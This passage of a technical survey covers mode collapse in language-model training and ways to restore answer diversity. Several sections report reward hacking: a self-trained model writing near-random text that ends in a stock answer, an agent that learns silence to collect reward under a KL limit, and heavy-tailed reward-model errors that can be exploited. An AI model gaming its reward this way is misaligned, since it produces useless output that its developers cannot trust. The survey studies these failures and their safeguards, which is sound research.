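| No bonus | 72.5% | 48.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Bonus of 0.6 before division | 0.6% | 36.5% | 71.0% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| Bonus of 0.6 after division | 71.7% | 48.7% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 52.8% |

Training without a bonus raised pass@1 by 13 points, although the majority answers became no more accurate. The model had mostly learned to give its majority answer every time. The same training lowered pass@32 by 25 points. Applying the bonus before the division prevented more than half of that drop, but it also eliminated nearly all of the gain in pass@1.

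The untrained model did best in the last three columns. For these problems, someone who could generate 32 answers and had a way to choose among them would have done better without the training. However, the selected problems were unfavourable to majority voting, so the figures are weak evidence of how much it usually helps.

Runs at other strengths supported the predicted thresholds. Collapse stopped at a bonus strength between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus came before the division, and between 1.2 and 1.8 when it came after. Adding the bonus before the division required a weaker bonus but wasn't clearly better. A bonus of 1.45 after the division gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@32 of 70.8%. About 13% of problems had collapsed in those runs, and 200 steps were too few to tell a stable mixture from a slow collapse. Stronger bonuses lowered pass@1 further, and in two of the six runs above the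 thresholds the model stopped giving answers in the required format.

### Training that improves and then collapses

In longer runs on larger datasets, the model can lose accuracy as well as variety. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, using votes among its own 32 answers to each problem as labels. Accuracy on three other sets of competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the base model's accuracy and 75% of what training with true labels eventually achieved. Then accuracy collapsed while the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

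A model that gives the same answer to every problem always agrees with itself, and this may be easier to learn than solving hard problems. The one-problem analysis doesn't predict this outcome, because it implies that the model should settle on its favoured answer to each problem separately.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking the votes from the base model once, before training, and keeping those labels fixed. Training stayed stable and reached an accuracy comparable to training with changing votes. The model could no longer get a high reward by repeating a single stock answer, because that answer would match few of the fixed labels. This comparison is good evidence that the changing votes cause the collapse. Fixed labels may have a drawback, though, because Wilson and colleagues found that they produce much less of the update that true labels would, even though they are nearly as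 accurate as fresh votes.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same dataset with five different rewards. They varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
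| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Next-token distributions with low entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High probability of the whole answer | Very short answers |

The last three failures have familiar causes. A whole answer becomes less probable as it gets longer, and per-token measures of confidence rise with repetition.

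The number of training problems also mattered. Training with majority voting remained stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model can quickly settle on an answer to each problem in a small set. All samples then receive the same reward, so training has nothing left to reinforce.

Other models show similar failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the only model tested that stayed stable under prolonged majority-vote training, but it collapsed after about 200 steps with a self-certainty reward. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty kept rising in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while their accuracy on math problems fell to zero.

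### How wrong votes can cancel out

When He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time with a confidence reward, it became more confident in its initial answer in 22 of 25 cases. But training on problems where the model initially favoured a wrong answer sometimes corrected its answers to other problems.

Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at whole batches. When a training step covers many problems, each problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. Errors that differ from problem to problem mostly cancel, while whatever the correct votes have in common adds up.

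They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote on 256 problems per step and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, nearly all of which were absent from the training data. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of these. By step 20 it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on other problems can therefore correct a wrong majority through the model's shared parameters, although voting on the problem itself can't. Hwang and Hwang saw no such improvement, possibly because they used only 16 problems per step and repeated each one about 25 times, which gives errors more chance to accumulate.

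Majority votes are a worse reward than true labels, even when most errors cancel. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of majority answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when votes were the reward and to 84.5% when true labels were.

Errors in a reward don't cancel out if they push the update in the same direction on every problem. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the update from each reward and the update from true labels, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping 20% according to the answers' length reduced it to 0.29. The cosine was 0.997 for a majority-vote reward, 0.961 for rewarding each answer in proportion to its frequency, as in Hwang and Hwang's one-problem model, and 0.902 for rewarding self-certainty.

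A preference for common or confident answers on every problem is thus more harmful than occasional wrong votes, although these cosines describe single updates to one model before training. Small errors can also build up over many updates. During nine steps of majority-vote training, they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would have.

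## When does a preference for typical answers help?

Rewarding a model for its own majority answers is risky because each training update changes the next vote. Voting without training avoids this feedback and often improves accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a well-known example in which PaLM-540B, an older Google model, solved 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one attempt each, and 74.4% when it submitted the most common of 40 answers. In such cases, an answer's frequency is evidence that it is correct.

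### When voting helps and when it hurts

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. The effect of voting depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. The table shows the chance that the vote is correct in two extreme cases, with ties broken at random.

| Votes | Every wrong answer is different | Every wrong answer is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% |
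| 5 | 71% | 32% |
| 9 | 94% | 27% |

If mistakes never coincide, any two matching votes must be correct, but if they always coincide, the wrong answer is the model's most common one, and more votes make it more likely to win. Accuracy improves steadily with the number of samples, as the *Guide* describes, only if the correct answer is the most common one.

A preference for typical answers often doesn't help on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's token entropy identified those problems in advance.

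Reasoning at length can make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. A higher log-probability could also predict a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, weighting votes by confidence never reliably beat a plain majority vote.

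### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Voting needs short final answers that a program can compare. *Reasoning with Sampling* instead samples whole texts, without training, from the base model's distribution raised to the power γ = 4. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that this distribution is also the optimum of training with a KL penalty when the only reward is a typicality preference, here with α = 3β. Sharpened sampling therefore shows how such a preference can affect accuracy without any information about correctness.

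Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution directly, because that would require summing over every possible text. The method approximates it by repeated rewriting:

1. The model extends its answer by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^γ · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}, where p is the base model's probability and q is the chance of proposing one version from the other.
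4. After ten such attempts, the model moves on to the next block.

On MATH-500, this method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares it with sampling each token at a temperature of 1/4 and with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on mathematics problems. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened | GRPO |
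|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

These gains are large for a method that uses no information about whether an answer is correct. However, low temperature alone provides about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is also weak evidence that sharpening helps, because GRPO made that model worse at programming.

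Sharpening didn't noticeably reduce the range of problems the model could solve. With many attempts per problem, its pass@k on MATH-500 matched the base model's, whereas GRPO's levelled off lower. But the sampler may have sharpened less than intended.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

Later samplers are much faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) runs 7 to 40 times as fast as the original and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. It extends many candidate texts at once and periodically copies the promising ones. Talwar and colleagues found that its candidates soon became near-copies of one another. In one run, 64 candidates ended up with only six distinct beginnings.

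They argue that these samplers work by finding probable texts and do not reproduce the sharpened distribution. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.9% with Power-SMC and 77.0% with the most probable of several low-temperature samples, judged by average log-probability per token. By contrast, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that picking the most probable of 32 samples was consistently worse than sharpened sampling. That comparison picked samples by ordinary log-likelihood, which may favour short texts.

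To test the sharpened distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, but the base version collapsed to very short answers, as the earlier results on empty translations would suggest. The faster samplers avoid this collapse because they don't match that distribution closely.

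Another limit is that sharpening can fail to help on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the original sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base. The sampler raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the sampler scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0% and reinforcement learning 23.1%. Sharpening also made the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself or to stop without a final answer.

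The same researchers traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to the roughly 4% of positions where the trained and base models preferred different next tokens. Using the trained model's choice at those positions, and sampling from the base model everywhere else, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The same opening word alone gave 13.2%. Adding the base model's favourite token at such positions gave 14.7%, so most of the improvement beyond the opening word came from the trained model's choices.

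### The condition for sharpening to help

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive exactly when more sharpening improves accuracy. A small increase in γ changes an answer's probability at the rate

dπ_γ(y)/dγ = π_γ(y) [log π_ref(y) − average log π_ref],

where the average is over the sharpened distribution π_γ. Summing this over all correct answers gives the change in accuracy P:

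dP/dγ = Cov(correctness, log π_ref) = P(1 − P)δ.

Here δ is the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. If P is 40% and δ is 0.5, raising γ by 0.1 improves accuracy by about 1.2 points. If δ is −0.5, accuracy falls by the same amount.

The sign of δ can differ between problems and can change as γ grows. At very large γ, only the most probable text matters. In a small test on 20 MATH-500 problems, one problem reached its best accuracy only at γ = 16, while another reached 100% at γ = 2. Any fixed exponent is therefore a compromise between problems.

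Sharpening whole texts can even undo the benefit of voting. Suppose a model has three ways of reaching the correct answer, each with a probability of 15%, and one way of reaching a particular wrong answer, with a probability of 25%. The correct answer wins a vote by 45% to 25%. At γ = 4, the wrong answer leads by 72% to 28%, leaving aside rarer texts, because sharpening favors the most probable single path, regardless of how many paths lead to the same answer.

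Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this kind of loss in practice. They drew eight answers to each problem and weighted the votes as γ = 4 would. Compared with equal votes, this lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%. A single random answer from that model scored 21.5%, so the answers with the most weight were worse than average.

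One remedy, used in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), is to sharpen the distribution of final answers instead of whole texts. With outputs of up to 8,192 tokens, this took about three minutes per problem, compared with 115 minutes for the original sampler. Plain majority voting still did best on MATH-500. Where a program can check answers, preferring typical ones adds little. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, the checked reward alone worked best on easier tasks, and adding mild sharpening (an exponent of 1.25) sometimes helped slightly on harder ones.

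### Typicality as protection against reward errors

Typicality can also be useful when it doesn't help identify the best of several good answers. A reward model may overrate strange texts that no rater saw, and penalizing unusual text makes these mistakes harder to exploit.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain the KL penalty as Bayesian inference in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayesian inference multiplies prior probabilities by the strength of new evidence. In the optimum π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence. A high reward can make an unlikely answer more plausible, but it has to outweigh the answer's low prior probability. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the score is slightly wrong.

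In this view, a typicality preference counts the prior more than once, since it raises π_ref to the power γ. Suppose a bad answer is a million times less likely than a good one under the reference model, but the reward model wrongly gives the bad answer a higher score. The table shows the resulting odds of the two answers.

| β | α | γ | Bad answer overrated by 1 | Bad answer overrated by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
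| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 485 to 1 for the bad answer | 2 × 10¹¹ to 1 for the bad answer |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 2,100 to 1 for the good answer | 235,000 to 1 for the bad answer |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 45 to 1 for the good answer | 485 to 1 for the bad answer |

Adding a typicality preference to a weak KL penalty protects against the smaller error. But doubling the KL penalty protects up to the same error, about 1.4, because that limit depends only on the total typicality weight, α + β. The stronger penalty also leaves γ at 1, but it makes the model respond less to real differences in quality.

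The Bayesian account describes the optimum, but training may behave differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments that compared an explicit KL penalty with stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, the penalty achieved a higher score from the reward model but no higher true reward.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different safeguard, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem using an agent that maximizes its stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those of human traders. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by base probability.

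This limits the harm from anything the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If every action has some hidden cost c that is never negative, multiplying by c and summing gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

If ordinary traders cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000. A smaller q allows better results but weakens the guarantee. Within the top fraction, actions keep the relative probabilities they had in the base distribution, so a quantilizer protects against unusual actions without further favouring the most common of several equally good ones.

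The bound is useful only if the base distribution is safe. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives one reason to hope it is: people may forget to penalise some failures, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. With q = 0.1, ten separate choices could make a harmful sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, so a designer would do better to quantilize over whole plans.

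### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty doesn't limit how much more likely any single action can become, because it penalizes the average change. Raising the chance of a disaster from one in a trillion to one in a hundred adds only 0.22 nats to the KL divergence. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make the disaster at most 1.25 times as likely.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when an optimiser can exploit this. The paper models the reward as true utility plus an error X, and considers how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a fraction 10/t of a model's answers have errors above t, and the model otherwise behaves like the reference model. These high-error answers add at least 10 to the average error. The table shows the KL divergence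 this requires.

| Chance of an error above t | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy-tailed) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| exp(−t) (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous reward with almost no KL penalty by occasionally giving an answer that is vastly overrated, while being no more useful than before. A typicality preference barely changes this, because it also penalizes the model only on the rare occasions when it gives such an answer. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty increases true utility, and that the increase has no limit if utility is unbounded.

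In tests, two open reward models gave rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring token sequences found none whose reward outweighed its KL penalty. However, errors in real reward models probably aren't independent of usefulness, so the reassuring theorem, which assumes they are, may not apply. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the failure that heavy tails cause, and verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 are already limited this way.

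### A policy of saying nothing

An agent with a bounded reward can still behave badly under a KL limit. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the reference model. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive the reply sounded. A hard limit kept the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

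The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, each with its own reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

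A KL limit of 10 nats would allow an agent to always do something that the reference model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way. They explain this difference between the model and real teachers with a theorem about idealised models that learn by imitating people. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model assigns a meaningful probability to simple behaviour, because people might start following some simple rule. An optimiser can switch to that behaviour with a one-off increase in KL divergence, and the size of this increase grows extremely slowly with more training data.

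A preference for typical outputs would do little to prevent this and could make it worse. Once a conversation has gone quiet, silence is the typical continuation, so the preference would reward it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of several plausible accounts of how people behave. When the accounts differ, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the accounts is correct, a KL limit measured against this model is at least as strict as one measured against the people themselves. No one has a practical way to build this model yet.

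### One right answer or many good ones

The covariance formula also applies to true utility that isn't simply right or wrong:

d(average r_true)/dγ = Cov(r_true, log π_ref).

A preference for typical answers can help on a problem with one right answer, where losing variety may do the user little harm. Someone who wants the sum of two numbers doesn't need several derivations. Even then, some variety is useful before the final choice, since a vote among sampled answers works only if they can disagree. Korbak and colleagues add that the spread of a model's answers can show how uncertain it is.

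Among equally good jokes, the covariance is zero, so sharpening can't make the average joke funnier. A vote would return the one about the mugging because the model produces it most often, but that is no reason to prefer it to the latte joke.

Many tasks have one correct result but several good ways to reach it. For example, a mathematics problem may have one answer and several proofs, and a program may have one correct output and many good designs. A developer can then use agreement to choose the answer or output without sharpening the distribution over proofs or designs.

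## What restores diversity, and at what cost?

Sampling more answers from a narrow model recovers little of the missing variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each of 128 graph-colouring problems eight times. Each problem had several valid solutions. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight attempts at each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On programming problems with several hundred valid answers each, about 500 attempts found between one and four. Raising the temperature found more solutions but sometimes reduced accuracy. Pooling answers from two different models also helped, because different models converge on different answers.

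Other remedies change the prompt, the training objective, the reward or the examples a model practises on.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. The user can then keep all of them or draw one at random according to the stated probabilities. In a variant, the user asks only for answers with a stated probability below a threshold, such as 10%. Lower thresholds give more varied answers.

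Zhang and colleagues explain the method with an extreme case. They assume that the model has collapsed completely, so it always gives whatever reply the base model considers most likely. That reply still depends on the request:

- Asked for one joke, the model always tells the most common joke.
- Asked for five jokes, it always gives the same list. Picking from the list at random gives each joke a 20% chance, however common the joke was in the base model.
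- Asked for jokes with probabilities, it always gives the same list with the same numbers. Picking according to those numbers reproduces the base model's distribution, provided that the numbers are right and no joke is missing.

If each stated probability is wrong by at most ε, so is each joke's chance of selection. The proof shows that a suitable reply would restore the base distribution, but not that a model gives such a reply. A list of five also can't cover thousands of possible jokes.

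Zhang and colleagues tested the stated probabilities on US states. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text. The close match is encouraging, but states are an easy case because a model can list all fifty and identify the large ones. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that the tests of stated probabilities covered closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages, and cites evidence that models often state too much confidence in their answers.

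*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that neither pretraining nor post-training rewards a model for calibrated output probabilities. Fine-tuning on made-up mathematical distributions improved sampling in 12 models, even for types of distribution that were not in the training data. Suitable training may therefore make the assumption behind verbalized sampling more realistic.

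### How much do the probabilities add?

Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with asking for a single answer and asking for a plain list. The diversity scores below use embedding distance and are averages across models. For the ratings, people judged pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Diversity: single | Diversity: list | Diversity: verbalized | Rating: single | Rating: list | Rating: verbalized |
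|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of single requests. Asking for a plain list provided 59% to 89% of that gain, probably because a model writing its second joke has the first in its context and can avoid repeating it. For poems and stories, people saw a larger benefit from adding the probabilities, but for jokes they saw hardly any.

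These comparisons count every answer in a list equally and ignore the probabilities the model gives. They show that asking for probabilities changes what a model writes, but they don't test whether those probabilities are accurate. The same is true of a test with 40 questions such as "Name a US state". A hundred single requests produced 10% of the valid answers on average, compared with 64% for plain lists and 67% for verbalized sampling. The share of correct answers fell from 100% to 96% with either kind of list.

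The method takes more time and computation than asking for one answer. The basic version somewhat lowered writing quality, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and some variants, such as asking the model to reason before writing its list, improved the larger models' writing quality.

The extra variety can help when making training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on worked solutions to them. Average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after training on problems from single requests, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

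The independent comparison *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage over a well-chosen plain list. It measured how many of the valid answers to simple questions a model produced when allowed up to 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same request, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

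Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting several answers in one reply. The success of either kind of list is also little evidence of why a model became narrow, because Zhang and colleagues' proof starts from a model that has already collapsed and would hold whatever caused the collapse.

### Changing the weights in the objective

Developers can also change what training aims for. Xiao and colleagues derived their entropy bonus by looking for a function R(π) that makes a model's answers match raters' preferences exactly. Training with this bonus maximises

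Σ π_i [r_i + R(π_i)].

At the optimum, r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every answer. For the probabilities to match the raters' preferences, π_i must be proportional to exp(r_i), so r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

d/dπ [π R(π)] = −log π + constant,

and integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount to the objective whatever the model does, so they don't affect the optimum. This leaves −log π, whose average is the entropy.

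Because rewarding entropy alone can produce gibberish, the practical version uses −log π only where the reference probability is above a threshold. Elsewhere it uses the ordinary KL term, −log(π/π_ref). This protects against gibberish but can make rare answers even rarer. For example, if four equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the threshold is 15%, the optimum gives the three common jokes 32% each and the rare one only 3%, about a third of its original share.

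The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with β = 1. The mismatch is the average KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's relative probabilities for two answers.

| Training | Mismatch | Average tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
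| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The mismatch fell by about 30%, but this is weak evidence of restored diversity. The reported entropy also fell, although it appears to be an average per token, so the longer answers may have had more entropy in total. Length could also explain some of the fall in mismatch. Xiao and colleagues suspect that when one answer is much more probable than another, the cause is often a difference in length. If most answers in the new runs stopped at a limit of 256 tokens, as the averages suggest, the differences in length would have largely disappeared.

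Slocum and colleagues report that separate weights for entropy and typicality lead to more varied outputs, and to higher accuracy on hard problems when a model has many attempts. Separate weights can also offset a typicality preference without removing it from the reward. If raters have a typicality weight of 0.1 and the entropy weight is 0.2, giving the penalty a typicality weight of 0.1 brings γ back to 1. However, raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the model less sensitive to quality. An advantage of 0.2 in true utility then multiplies a joke's odds by 2.7 instead of 7.4.

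*SAGE* (2026) reports that weakening or replacing the KL penalty can raise pass@k, but often makes training unstable or lowers pass@1. When d'Aliberti and colleagues strengthened the penalty instead, the model's solutions stayed more varied, but it solved fewer problems within eight attempts.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that penalties such as the forward KL divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. The forward KL optimum only preserves the reference model's proportions among answers with equal reward. The gain may come from how the model reaches that optimum, because the penalty keeps training it on samples from its starting version. Li and colleagues call this a rehearsal mechanism.

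### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the ordinary KL optimum is diverse. Under an ordinary KL penalty, a rare answer draws level with a common one when its reward is higher by β log [π_ref(common)/π_ref(rare)]. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), makes this true for all good answers. It takes a good answer z that is common under the reference model as an anchor, and gives every other good answer y the reward

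r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

The product π_ref(y) exp(r/β) is then the same for every good answer, so the optimum makes them all equally likely. The extra reward scales with β, so the correction is right at any penalty strength. For example, a joke that is a quarter as common as the anchor gets an extra 0.14 when β = 0.1 and an extra 0.0014 when β = 0.001. If there are no good answers, the optimum stays close to the reference model.

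GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality in language models, on tasks with and without verifiable rewards, and in a model that designs molecules. MARA worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty, but neither penalty was enough without it.

MARA requires the developer to set a threshold for which answers count as good, and it removes differences above that threshold, so a brilliant joke becomes no more likely than an acceptable one. MARA is also harder to apply to long texts. Two good stories can differ by 60 in log-probability, and at β = 0.1 the less likely one needs an extra reward of 6 to make up for this, which is far larger than most reward differences due to quality. Since there are many more good long texts than good short ones, making every good text equally likely would also favour long ones.

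### Dividing the reward by an outcome's frequency

IPS-GRPO, the remedy proposed in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't need the reference model's probabilities. It divides each answer's reward by the share of the sampled group that reached the same outcome. Under the plain gradient, the logits then change at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_j.

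This rate is zero when p_i = r_i/Σ r_j, so each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong one has 20%. Their rates are 0, 0.4 and −0.4, so the rarer correct answer replaces the wrong one until both correct answers have 50%.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions. The tasks are to find causal graphs that fit experimental data, block structures that match a view from above, and logical rules that explain genetic observations. The table shows the share of all valid solutions that each trained model found. FlowRL is an earlier method that also aims for probabilities proportional to reward.

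| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These improvements are large, but their size depends on the settings. A rare outcome can receive a very large reward, so the method sets a minimum for the estimated frequency. Across 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency, the result on causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. Every combination beat GRPO, but the headline figure comes from the best combination.

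In a search for drug-like molecules, IPS-GRPO replaced the learning rule in REINVENT, an established method. With 10,000 evaluations, the number of different molecules scoring above 0.85 rose from 418 to 1,580. On a harder version with 5,000 evaluations, the number scoring above 0.80 rose from 1 to 1,478. The comparison doesn't include ordinary GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from dividing by frequency.

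Probabilities proportional to reward are a poor target when mediocre outcomes greatly outnumber good ones. If four outcomes have a reward of 1 and a thousand have a reward of 0.1, the model would produce one of the best four less than 4% of the time. Rewards of 0 or 1 avoid this problem. The method also needs a way to tell when two answers have the same outcome. If it counts 16 differently worded stories in a group as separate outcomes, each has a frequency of 1/16, so the method multiplies every reward by 16 and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change.

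### Paying for rarity

Other methods simply pay more for rare answers. A bonus of −c log π_ref is a negative typicality weight, which changes the sharpening exponent to

γ = 1 + (α − c)/β.

A bonus of −c log π instead measures rarity with the model in training. It adds c to the entropy weight and gives

γ = (α + β)/(β + c).

The table applies both to the four equally good jokes, with α and β at 0.1.

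| c | Rare under the reference model: γ | Most common joke | Rarest joke | Rare under the current model: γ | Most common joke | Rarest joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 53% | 3% | 2 | 53% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 40% | 10% | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.67 | 35% | 14% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 12% | 48% | 0.5 | 33% | 16% |

Rewarding rarity under the reference model can make the jokes equally likely, but too large a bonus favours the strangest ones. The bonus also removes the KL penalty's protection against nonsense. A bonus for rarity under the current model can't end up favouring the strangest of several tied answers, because a joke loses its bonus as it becomes common. However, it makes the model respond less to differences in quality.

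*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps the bonus small by using ranks. It sorts the G answers in a group from most to least probable and sets the reward to

r_i = R_i [1 − 0.25 (G − rank_i)/G],

where R_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most probable answer earns about 0.75 if it is correct, and the least probable earns nearly 1. Wrong answers still earn nothing, so the model can't gain by being unusual and wrong. The aim is to raise pass@k at large k, because ordinary GRPO rarely reinforced improbable correct answers.

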